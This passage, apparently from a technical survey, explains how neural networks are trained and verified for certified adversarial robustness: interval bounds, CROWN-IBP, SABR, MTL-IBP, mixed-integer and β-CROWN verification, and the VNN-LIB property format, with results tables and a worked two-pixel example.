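Gowal and colleagues explain the result by arguing that training changes the network until its interval bounds are tight. Their measurements support this. On the MNIST network for radius 0.3, intervals alone give a certified error of 8.21%, against 8.05% with the exact solver. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures are 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap is larger at 2/255, where they are 55.88% and 49.98%. Wong and Kolter's random network was a poor guide to how intervals would perform on a network trained to suit them.

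Adaptation explains why interval training works, but not why it beats training on a tighter bound, since a network can adapt to that too. Zhang and colleagues show how specialised the adaptation is. They trained networks with interval bounds and then checked them with two linear methods, Wong and Kolter's bound and CROWN, a similar bound that chooses a separate slope α for each unstable ReLU. Both are usually much tighter than interval bounds, but on these networks they gave higher certified errors, which are listed in the table.

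| Dataset | Radius | Intervals | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

Interval bounds can be tighter than those of the fast linear methods because these methods replace the two lower edges of each ReLU's triangle with a single line, a = αh. For a ReLU with inputs from −0.3 to 0.1, Wong and Kolter's slope is 0.25, so the line allows an output of −0.075, while an interval never allows an output below zero. The full linear program keeps both edges, so its bounds are never looser than interval bounds.

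A second explanation is speed. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with PGD training and two minutes with the linear method, even with random projections. Gowal and colleagues could therefore use larger networks and try more settings. Their largest CIFAR-10 network has 230,000 hidden units, and they could not run the linear method on it. But network size does not fully explain the results, because the ranking at equal size depends on the radius. At 8/255, the smallest network had a certified error of 72.93% with intervals, against a published 79.25% with the linear method. At 2/255, the linear method had the lower error, 52.75% against 56.43% for intervals.

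Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear relaxations constrain the weights too strongly at large radii. They trained a small MNIST network while raising the radius from 0 to 0.3, and tracked the size of its second-layer weights. With the linear method, the weights never grew, and from a radius of about 0.2 they shrank slightly while the certified error began to climb. With their method, which ends training with interval bounds, the weights kept growing and the error rose little. They plot this for only one layer of one small network.

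The explanation that later papers cite most often is that tighter methods give poor results because their training problems are too hard to solve, which Müller and colleagues credit to Nikola Jovanović and others. CROWN's rule for choosing slopes, which sets α to 1 if u is greater than |l| and to 0 otherwise, shows one way this can happen. For a ReLU with inputs from −0.2 to about 0.2, a tiny change in the weights can move the lowest allowed output from 0 to −0.2. The gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds avoid the problem because they change continuously with the weights.

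These explanations are compatible, and none of the experiments fully separates them. The most consistent finding is that tighter bounds help in training when the radius is small, while intervals do better when it is large.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to combine the two. It takes l and u for the hidden units, the slow part of the linear methods, from an interval pass and uses the linear backward pass only for the margins. The training loss then uses

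(1 − β) · (interval margin) + β · (linear margin).

Both are valid lower bounds, so any weighted average of them is valid. In the two-pixel example, the bounds are −0.05 and 0.05, and β = 0.5 gives an average of 0. Training usually starts with β = 1, because intervals are loosest then, and lowers β to 0 as the radius grows.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this reduced the lowest certified error from 70.81% with intervals alone to 66.94%. At 2/255, where Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, the error fell from 55.19% to 46.03%. When Kaulen and colleagues later used an automatic search to choose the final β, it also favoured high values at 2/255 and values near zero at 8/255.

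### Training on losses that are not bounds

Interval training makes networks easy to certify but lowers their clean accuracy. Müller and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the width of the output interval. The certified margin is the centre of that interval minus its half-width, so training can improve it either by classifying the central image with more confidence or by shrinking the half-width. Shrinking the half-width restricts the weights and leaves the network less able to fit the images.

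Their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), propagates a smaller box:

1. Choose a half-width τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
2. Run PGD in the full ball to find an image with a high loss.
3. Clip that image to the ball of radius ε − τ around x, so that a box of half-width τ around it stays inside the full ball.
4. Send this small box through the network and compute the loss from its interval bounds.

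With λ = 1 this is ordinary interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Shrinking the box often narrows the output by a larger factor, because most ReLUs in trained networks receive negative inputs. For example, if a ReLU's input interval is centred at −1, a half-width of 3 gives outputs from 0 to 2. Reducing the half-width to 1.5 gives outputs from 0 to 0.5, a quarter of the range.

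In the two-pixel example, λ = 0.2 gives τ = 0.02. If PGD finds the corner (0.6, 0.6), clipping moves it to (0.58, 0.58), and the small box runs from 0.56 to 0.6 in both pixels. The interval bound on the margin is then 0.35 − 0.04 − 0.2 = 0.11, compared with −0.05 for the full ball.

This number is not guaranteed to hold for the rest of the ball. Suppose PGD starts at (0.42, 0.5). Both ReLUs are off there, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at that point. They are also off throughout the small box around it, where SABR computes a margin of 0.35. The ball contains images with a margin of 0.15, so the loss is lower than the true worst case. A quarter of the possible starting points in this ball have the same problem.

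De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, obtain a similar effect more simply. Their MTL-IBP loss is

(1 − α) · (loss at the attack point) + α · (interval loss over the full ball).

This α is unrelated to the slopes of the ReLU relaxation. In the two-pixel example, the interval loss is 0.718 and the true worst-case loss is 0.621. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.631 if the attack finds a worst point. If the attack gets stuck at a margin of 0.35, the loss is 0.552, so MTL-IBP can also underestimate the worst case.

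De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if one parameter can raise the loss continuously from the attack loss to the certified loss. SABR is expressive, and so are two variants of MTL-IBP, one that averages the margins and one that averages the logarithms of the losses. The three losses they proposed, MTL-IBP and these two variants, all matched or beat earlier results, so the exact form of the loss seems to matter less than being able to tune the mixture. They also question the usual motivation for such methods, approximating the worst-case loss more accurately, because the parameter values that gave the closest approximation in their experiments did not always give the best networks.

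Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP trains on a proven bound, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. A verifier, usually a complete one, has to prove this after training. The gain from using a complete verifier depends on the radius. For the published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN alone certifies 51.35% of the test images and a complete verifier certifies 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%.

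### Comparing methods over the whole trade-off

Every method here has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report one hand-picked compromise. If one network has higher clean accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, neither method is clearly better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

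One study trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and radius, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the duration of the radius increase and the mixing weights, in three runs of 100. Fast incomplete verifiers guided the search, and a complete verifier then checked the best networks.

The table compares published CIFAR-10 results with those of networks from these searches. Kaulen and colleagues picked each network to compare well with the published one, so each network they picked is a single point on its method's front. The published IBP results come from an improved version of IBP that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2021.

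| Radius | Method | Published clean accuracy | Published certified accuracy | Retuned clean accuracy | Retuned certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 76.78% | 59.86% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 79.95% | 63.99% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.59% | 35.09% |
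| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% | 33.38% | 55.11% | 33.77% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% | 35.13% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% | 35.44% | 55.29% | 34.49% |

At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than the older methods and are the only two methods on the combined front. SABR tends to reach higher clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 64.54%, by a small margin.

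At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. Retuning narrows the spread in their clean accuracies from the published seven points to less than three. Plain IBP has the highest retuned certified accuracy, 35.35%, at a clean accuracy of 50.98%. Its lead over MTL-IBP's best, 35.27%, is within the variation between repeated training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to half a point. Much of the apparent progress at this radius therefore came from better tuning. The CROWN-IBP gain also reflects a change of architecture from the published result.

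Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP benefit from a larger weight κ on the ordinary loss. Papers written after IBP and CROWN-IBP were introduced had dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss as unnecessary, which made the two methods look weaker than they are.

Gowal and colleagues' 2018 network had a certified accuracy of 32.0% at 8/255, so eight years of work on interval training have added little more than three points. The adversarial distillation method mentioned earlier reaches 35.8%. Progress at small radii has been faster. Kaulen and colleagues used MTL-IBP to raise the best certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) at 1/255 from 27.73% to 30.67%, and clean accuracy from 35.97% to 39.75%.

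### Boxes around words

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) applies the same box to text, using sequence models such as Mamba, which read one token at a time and summarise the text in a fixed-size state. Each token is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers, and the attacker may change each number by up to ε. Because words are discrete, Xie and Alanwar also test a box large enough to contain the embeddings of a word's near-synonyms.

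Each step updates the state as

new state = a · (old state) + u,

where a and u depend on the current token. In Mamba, every state entry has its own a between 0 and 1. Given the intervals for a and u, repeating the update then adds no looseness, however long the text. Models that rotate their state behave differently. In one two-dimensional example, each step shortens the state by a factor of 0.85 and turns it by 45 degrees, so the true state never moves farther than 4.7ε from zero. The box has to cover the turned box with a new upright one, and grows by a factor approaching 1.2 per step. After 50 steps, its half-width is more than 22,000ε. Discs avoid this problem because turning a disc does not enlarge it.

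Xie and Alanwar also trained small models on a bound that covers any number of repetitions of an altered passage. On one task, a simpler relative of Mamba kept its clean accuracy above 80% in every run and received nearly as many certificates as it did for the text without the added passage. Mamba's clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the main alternative to these methods, does not depend on the network's internals. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that it works with almost any architecture, whereas interval methods need special training and support fewer designs. Smoothing's certificate applies to the majority vote and, because it relies on sampling, holds only with a chosen high probability.

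With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common class, p₂ an upper limit for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is an ℓ2 radius. The noise is spread equally in all directions, so the effect of shifting an image on the distribution of its noisy copies depends only on the straight-line length of the shift.

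An ℓ∞ guarantee requires an ℓ2 ball that contains the whole box, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as its sides. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√n. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, r is 1.16, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10. To reach 8/255 with the same noise, the network would have to give the same answer on about 99.975% of the noisy copies, even though the noise has a standard deviation of half the pixel range. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.8/255.

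## Exact verification by mixed-integer programming: four training methods compared

Certified errors aren't a fair way to rank training methods because they depend on the bound as much as on the network, as the semidefinite and linear bounds showed. A complete verifier avoids this problem if it runs to the end. Tjeng and colleagues built one using mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. They ran it on networks trained with four methods: Wong and Kolter's linear bound, its later version with random projections, the semidefinite bound, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with PGD.

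All four methods train networks to be robust over the ℓ∞ ball, so the verifier could use the same two inequalities per pixel for every network. Only the weights, the image and the radius change from one problem to the next. If one method had used the ℓ2 ball, the comparison would have tested at least one network against changes it wasn't trained to resist.

### Encoding a ReLU with an on-off variable

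Let h be the input of an unstable ReLU, with l ≤ h ≤ u over the ball, and let y be its output. (The triangle relaxation above used a for the output. Here a is a new variable, equal to 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off.) The encoding is

y ≤ h − l(1 − a),  y ≥ h,  y ≤ ua,  y ≥ 0,  with a equal to 0 or 1.

When a = 0, the last two inequalities become y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, so y = 0. The second inequality then requires h ≤ 0, which is right for a ReLU that is off, and the first only repeats that h ≥ l. When a = 1, the first two inequalities become y ≤ h and y ≥ h, so y = h. The fourth then requires h ≥ 0, and the third only repeats that h ≤ u. At h = 0, a can take either value, and both give y = 0.

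The four inequalities are linear, so the only nonlinear condition left is that a must be 0 or 1. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the possible pairs (h, y) fill exactly the triangle from Wong and Kolter's relaxation. The exact encoding therefore differs from the relaxation only in this condition, which applies once per unstable ReLU.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the encoding is exact if l and u are valid. An invalid range can produce a false certificate. In the two-pixel example at radius 0.1, both ReLUs have u = 0.2. If a bug set u to 0.05, the constraints would exclude every image with h above 0.05, and the solver would report a smallest margin of 0.25, which is too high.

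The usual name for the encoding is "big-M", after the large constant M that older versions used in place of −l and u.

### Searching for a counterexample

To look for a counterexample, the verifier adds the opposite of robustness as a constraint:

score of the true class < highest score among the other classes.

Any x' in the ball that satisfies this constraint and the network's equations is an adversarial example. If the solver shows that no values satisfy all the constraints, the network is robust at this image, because every image in the ball satisfies the other constraints and so must violate the added one.

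The highest score is a maximum, which is not linear either. Tjeng and colleagues give each candidate class its own 0/1 variable and require exactly one of them to be 1. The maximum m must be at least every score sⱼ, and

m ≤ sⱼ + (1 − aⱼ)(U − lⱼ),

where lⱼ is the lowest possible value of sⱼ and U is the highest value that any other candidate can reach. For the class with aⱼ = 1, this gives m = sⱼ. For the others, the inequality has no effect. A class whose highest possible score lies below another class's lowest can never win, so the verifier leaves it out. One search then covers all the wrong classes, instead of nine separate minimisations.

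Solvers handle the 0/1 variables by branch and bound. They first let each variable a take any value from 0 to 1 and solve the resulting linear program. If this program has no solution, the proof is complete. Otherwise they pick a variable with a fractional value, create one subproblem with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and treat each the same way. In the worst case they have to visit every on-off pattern, but often a few linear programs are enough.

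### The two-pixel example solved exactly

Two ReLUs have only four on/off patterns, and under each one the network's output is a linear function of the pixels. The results below are for radius 0.1.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Largest y₁ + y₂ | Smallest margin | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0.35 | (0.4, 0.5), for instance |
| on | off | 0.2 | 0.15 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| off | on | 0.2 | 0.15 | (0.6, 0.6) |
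| on | on | 0.2 | 0.15 | z₁ = 0.6 with any z₂ |

The smallest margin in the ball is therefore 0.15. For a general radius ε it is 0.35 − 2ε, so the network is robust at this image for every radius below 0.175. Interval bounds certify radii only up to 0.0875, the linear program up to about 0.117, and the semidefinite bound up to about 0.145.

At radius 0.1 the linear program proves robustness, so the solver doesn't need to branch. At radius 0.15 it does, because the linear program's bound is −0.10, while the true minimum is 0.05. If it splits on the first ReLU, the bound with that ReLU off rises to 0.05, which finishes that subproblem. With the ReLU on, the bound is still −0.10, because at (0.65, 0.35) the second ReLU's triangle allows an output of 0.15 where the real output is 0. Splitting this subproblem on the second ReLU gives a bound of 0.05 in both cases, which completes the proof after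 five linear programs, including the original one.

### How the ball fixes most of the ReLUs

A stable ReLU needs no 0/1 variable, so the verifier should prove as many ReLUs stable as it can before the search starts. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the range of each ReLU's input with interval arithmetic, which takes little time. If the upper limit is at most 0 or the lower limit is at least 0, the ReLU is stable and they stop there. Otherwise, they solve linear programs to narrow the range. They never need to do this in the first layer, because interval arithmetic gives exact ranges there.

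They removed one part at a time to see what each contributes, and verified Wong and Kolter's MNIST network at radius 0.1 each time. Times are average seconds per image.

| Version | Computing ranges | Search | Total | Average linear programs in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| No interval step first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 |
| Ball not used for the ranges | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 |
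| Symmetric ranges, −M to M | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 |

In the third version, the ranges cover all valid images, so the verifier can compute them once and reuse them. Computing them takes about an hour, which the table excludes. The search still takes about 700 times as long as in the full method.

The last version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as three earlier MILP verifiers did. For a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 0.1, the relaxation allows an output of at most 0.09 at h = 0 with the true range, but 0.5 with the range −1 to 1. Nearly all the extra time went into computing the ranges, presumably because a loose relaxation in one layer leaves more ReLUs undecided in the next.

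The number of unstable ReLUs varies a great deal with training. The next table gives averages per image.

| Network | Trained on | Radius | ReLUs | Unstable | Classes ruled out | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear bound | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, same design | PGD | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Linear bound | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
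| MNIST, two layers of 200 | PGD | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, one layer of 500 | Semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Linear bound | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 |

The first two networks have the same design, but verification takes almost 40 times as long after PGD training. In the last two rows, the residual network has six times as many unstable ReLUs as the semidefinite one but takes a twentieth of the time, so the number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain verification time. It seems to help that the ranges alone rule out most wrong classes on the residual network, whereas they rule out none on the semidefinite one.

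On the first network, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching. The stability of this network's ReLUs also depends closely on the training radius. When Tjeng and colleagues enlarged the ball, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply just past a radius of 0.102. They saw no such jump on the semidefinite network or the smaller PGD-trained one.

### The exact error rates

The verifier had 1,200 seconds per image on eight ordinary processor cores. In the main results below, a single figure means that it settled every test image, and an interval means that it ran out of time on some.

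| Network | Trained on | Radius | Error under PGD | Exact error | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, same design | PGD | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Linear bound | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% |
| MNIST, two layers of 200 | PGD | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
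| MNIST, one layer of 500 | Semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Linear bound | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Linear bound | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Linear bound | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

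The 4.38% in the first row was the first exact error rate over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 for any MNIST classifier. Verifying all 10,000 test images took about ten hours, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics processor. The commercial solver Gurobi resolved every image, but the free solvers only bounded the error, Cbc between 4.30% and 4.82% and GLPK between 3.50% and 7.30%. GLPK's lower bound shows that it found fewer adversarial examples than PGD.

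At radius 0.3, the earlier bounds gave the small convolutional network a lower certified error than the large one, 35% against 42%, but exact verification shows that the large network has the lower error. The bound was looser on the large network, so choosing between the two by certified error would have meant picking the less robust one.

The fairest comparison doesn't settle the main question of whether training on a bound beats training on attacks. The two small convolutional networks at radius 0.1 have the same design, and PGD attacks give them nearly the same error. The network trained on the linear bound has a worst-case error of exactly 4.38%, while the PGD-trained network's is only known to be between 4.21% and 7.21%. The PGD-trained network is better on unaltered digits, with 0.96% error against 1.89%. Tjeng and colleagues also penalised large weights when training it, which tends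 to make a network easier to verify, so it isn't a pure case of adversarial training.

For the semidefinite network, the verifier timed out on about one image in six. Raghunathan and colleagues' own bound certifies 372 of these undecided images, so the verifier isn't uniformly stronger than the older method on this network. Combining both sets of certificates would lower the upper limit from 30.81% to about 27.1%.

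Many of this network's weights were close to zero, which slowed the solver without doing much for accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero and rescaled the rest. The clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, the average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the error under attack now lay between 15.03% and 18.26%. This guarantee covers only the new network, but that network is the better choice for someone who needs a certified classifier.

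On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, exact verification improved the residual network's bound by less than one point. The network actually fails on at least 77% of the images, so its poor certified accuracy resulted from training, and a better verifier could not have raised it much.

### Attacks that PGD misses

The verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for others that PGD had missed. At radius 0.1, PGD missed 27 vulnerable digits on the small network trained with the linear bound. At 0.3, it missed 309 on the network of the same design and at least 442 on the large one. At 0.4, it missed 976, giving an error of 39.22% when the exact figure was 48.98%.

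PGD misses an attack when its random start leads to a point with no attack nearby. In the two-pixel example with radius 0.18, the images along the edge z₁ = 0.68 are misclassified, with a margin of −0.01. A run that starts in the quarter of the square where the gradient is zero never reaches them.

PGD fails most often on images whose nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network trained so that its nearest adversarial examples lie just under ε away would therefore look robust under PGD without being so. But their PGD used only one random start per image, and repeated starts or a stronger attack would have missed fewer adversarial examples.

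### Tighter encodings

The big-M encoding is as tight as possible if all we know about a ReLU is the range of h. But h is a weighted sum of inputs that have ranges of their own, and Tsay and colleagues use this to strengthen the relaxation.

The two-pixel example shows how much there is to gain. The first ReLU returns either 0 or z₁ − z₂. Since z₁ ≤ 0.6 and z₂ ≤ 0.6, neither value can exceed 0.6 − z₂, so y₁ ≤ 0.6 − z₂. The second returns either 0 or z₁ + z₂ − 1, and by the same reasoning y₂ ≤ z₂ − 0.4. Adding the two gives

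y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.2,

which proves the exact margin of 0.15 with no branching. The triangles alone gave 0.05. The extra strength comes from the ball's bounds on single pixels, which the triangle uses only through l and u.

A ReLU with n inputs can have 2ⁿ such inequalities, but replacing them with about n extra variables per ReLU slows every linear program in the search. Tsay and colleagues compromise by dividing the inputs into a few groups and treating each group's weighted sum as one input. A single group gives the big-M encoding, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU. In their experiments, intermediate versions solved 25% more problems within an hour than big-M and were 2.2 times as fast on average on the problems solved.

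### Branch and bound with fast bounds

The larger gains came from keeping the branching but dropping the linear programs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bounds each subproblem with a backward pass like the one Wong and Kolter use in training. Unlike general linear programming solvers, this pass can run on many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

The earlier backward passes had no way to use the information from a split. Suppose the first ReLU is off, so that z₁ ≤ z₂, and a later unit computes 2z₁ − z₂. Over the square of radius 0.1 this sum can reach 0.8, but with z₁ ≤ z₂ it can't exceed 0.6. Wang and colleagues give each split a multiplier β of at least zero (unrelated to the β of CROWN-IBP). Here they would add β(z₂ − z₁), which is never negative on this branch, so the total is still a valid upper bound:

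2z₁ − z₂ + β(z₂ − z₁).

With β = 1 it reduces to z₁, which is at most 0.6. For a whole network, the lower bound on the margin has the form

v·x − ε‖v‖₁ + c,

where v and c depend on the multipliers. The ball again contributes only the term with ε, and every choice of β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. A few gradient steps are enough to find good values. With the best multipliers and slopes, the bound equals that of the linear program with the same ranges for the ReLUs. If two splits contradict each other, so that no image satisfies both, the bound can grow without limit, and the verifier can discard the subproblem. Without the multipliers it would miss such cases and wouldn't be complete.

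The table compares this method with two older ones on 100 robustness problems for each of two CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per problem.

| Verifier | Base network: seconds | Base: timeouts | Deep network: seconds | Deep: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet (mixed-integer solver) | 2,850 | 68% | 2,302 | 40% |
| BaBSR (branching with linear programs) | 2,368 | 36% | 2,751 | 39% |
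| β-CROWN with branching | 118 | 3% | 5.7 | 0% |

On the base network, β-CROWN went through about 208,000 subproblems on average and BaBSR about 1,000. β-CROWN's advantage there comes mostly from its speed on each subproblem. The comparison somewhat overstates that advantage, because the older programs ran on CPUs and MIPplanet randomly chooses which ReLU to split.

The choice of split matters a good deal. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test splits two levels deep before committing to one near the top of the search. In one of their two verifiers, a split that stabilises *a* ReLUs on one side and *b* on the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilises five on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine and one scores 0.8, because it leaves one subproblem almost as hard as before. Lookahead solved up to 57%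 more problems.

A verifier can also split the ball itself, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. Cutting one pixel's interval in two gives two smaller boxes, so every formula for boxes still applies. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) also cuts away parts of the box that are already proved safe. In the two-pixel example at radius 0.15, the linear relaxation shows that the margin is at least 0.55 − z₁, so images with z₁ below 0.55 are safe and only the strip from 0.55 to 0.65 remains. Recomputing the ranges on that strip proves everything below about 0.633 safe, and a third round gives a positive bound on the rest, which completes the proof without any splitting. On a benchmark of neural controllers, a more thorough form of this clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%.

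These methods have helped most with PGD-trained networks, which the mixed-integer verifier had trouble certifying. On one such MNIST network at radius 0.3, the plain backward pass certifies 1% of 200 test images. β-CROWN certified 70.5% in 2021, and Zhou and colleagues reached 76.0% in 2025, at about six seconds per certified image. Attacks show that no verifier can exceed 76.5%. On a larger CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, the gap is still large, with 51.5% certified and an upper limit of 65.0%.

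Verifiers still use mixed-integer programming, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the leading ones no longer rely on it alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN, the verifier built around Wang and colleagues' method, still uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks, with ReLU ranges from its own fast bounds. The newer tool Bright can also pass subproblems to such a solver. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still formulates robustness over the whole network as a big-M program.

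## The ball in a solver's input file: VNN-LIB and the verification competition

The verifiers in the previous section search in different ways, but most current ones read the same two input files, one for the network and one for the property to check. For local robustness, the property file gives the limits of the ball and the outputs that would count as a mistake.

The network file is in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format for moving trained models between machine-learning frameworks. The property file is in VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) bases this format on SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping the files separate lets a verifier check the same network file that the user will later run.

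### The property file for the two-pixel example

Suppose the two-pixel network returns two scores, 0.35 for the true class and ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) for the other class. Their difference is the margin used so far. At radius 0.1, the property file in version 1.0 of the format is

```
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The comparison sign comes before the two values it compares, so the first line means X_0 ≤ 0.6. X variables are inputs and Y variables are outputs, both numbered from zero. The first two lines keep the first pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next two do the same for the second pixel. The last line requires the wrong class to score at least as high as the true one.

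A VNN-LIB file contains the lower and upper limits for each input, but not the image or radius they were computed from. Whoever writes the file has to add and subtract ε, clip the results to the valid pixel range and apply any normalisation, and a verifier can't detect a mistake in these steps.

### Why "unsatisfiable" means robust

All the assertions must hold at once, so the five lines describe a counterexample, an image in the ball that the network misclassifies. If the verifier returns `unsat` (unsatisfiable), no such image exists and the network is robust. If it returns `sat`, it must also supply the image. For radius 0.18, which gives limits of 0.32 and 0.68, one valid counterexample is (0.68, 0.5), where the wrong class scores 0.36.

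VNN-LIB can describe robustness only indirectly, because robustness is a claim about every image in the ball and the format has no way to write "for every". Roy and colleagues define a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true. The user therefore has to state the opposite of robustness, as in the mixed-integer search of the previous section.

With ten classes, a counterexample needs only one of the nine wrong classes to catch up with the true one. If the true class is number 3, the output assertion is

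```
(assert (or (<= Y_3 Y_0) (<= Y_3 Y_1) (<= Y_3 Y_2)
            (<= Y_3 Y_4) (<= Y_3 Y_5) (<= Y_3 Y_6)
            (<= Y_3 Y_7) (<= Y_3 Y_8) (<= Y_3 Y_9)))
```

Nine separate assertions would be a serious error, because they would require an image on which all nine wrong classes match or beat the true class. Such an image may not exist even for a network that is easy to fool. The verifier would then return `unsat`, which is correct for the file as written but doesn't show that the network is robust.

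Demarchi and colleagues use output conditions to describe safe behaviour rather than a counterexample. In their adaptive cruise control example, the file limits three inputs and requires the acceleration to lie between −3 and 1, the safe range. A verifier that reads the file as a description of a counterexample would immediately find an ordinary safe acceleration and report a violation.

### What version 2.0 changes

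Roy and colleagues attribute such ambiguity to the lack of a formal definition. Version 1.0 did not define mathematically what a query means, and it had no precise grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. In a CIFAR-10 image stored one colour at a time, for example, the top left value of the second colour could be named either `X_1-0-0` or `X_1024`.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, along with ready-made parsers that run between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as those in some existing verifiers. After a line with the version number, the two-pixel file now reads

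```
(declare-network two_pixel
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.4))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The first three lines declare a network whose input and output are each a list of two numbers, and they state the type of those numbers. The type `float32` is single-precision floating point, which many networks run in and which has about seven significant digits. With the type `real`, the verifier may treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, and the user accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. Many verifiers already assumed exact arithmetic, but a version 1.0 file could not record that assumption.

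The `float32` type is only as precisely defined as ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including the exact function each model computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. A working group has been formalizing part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

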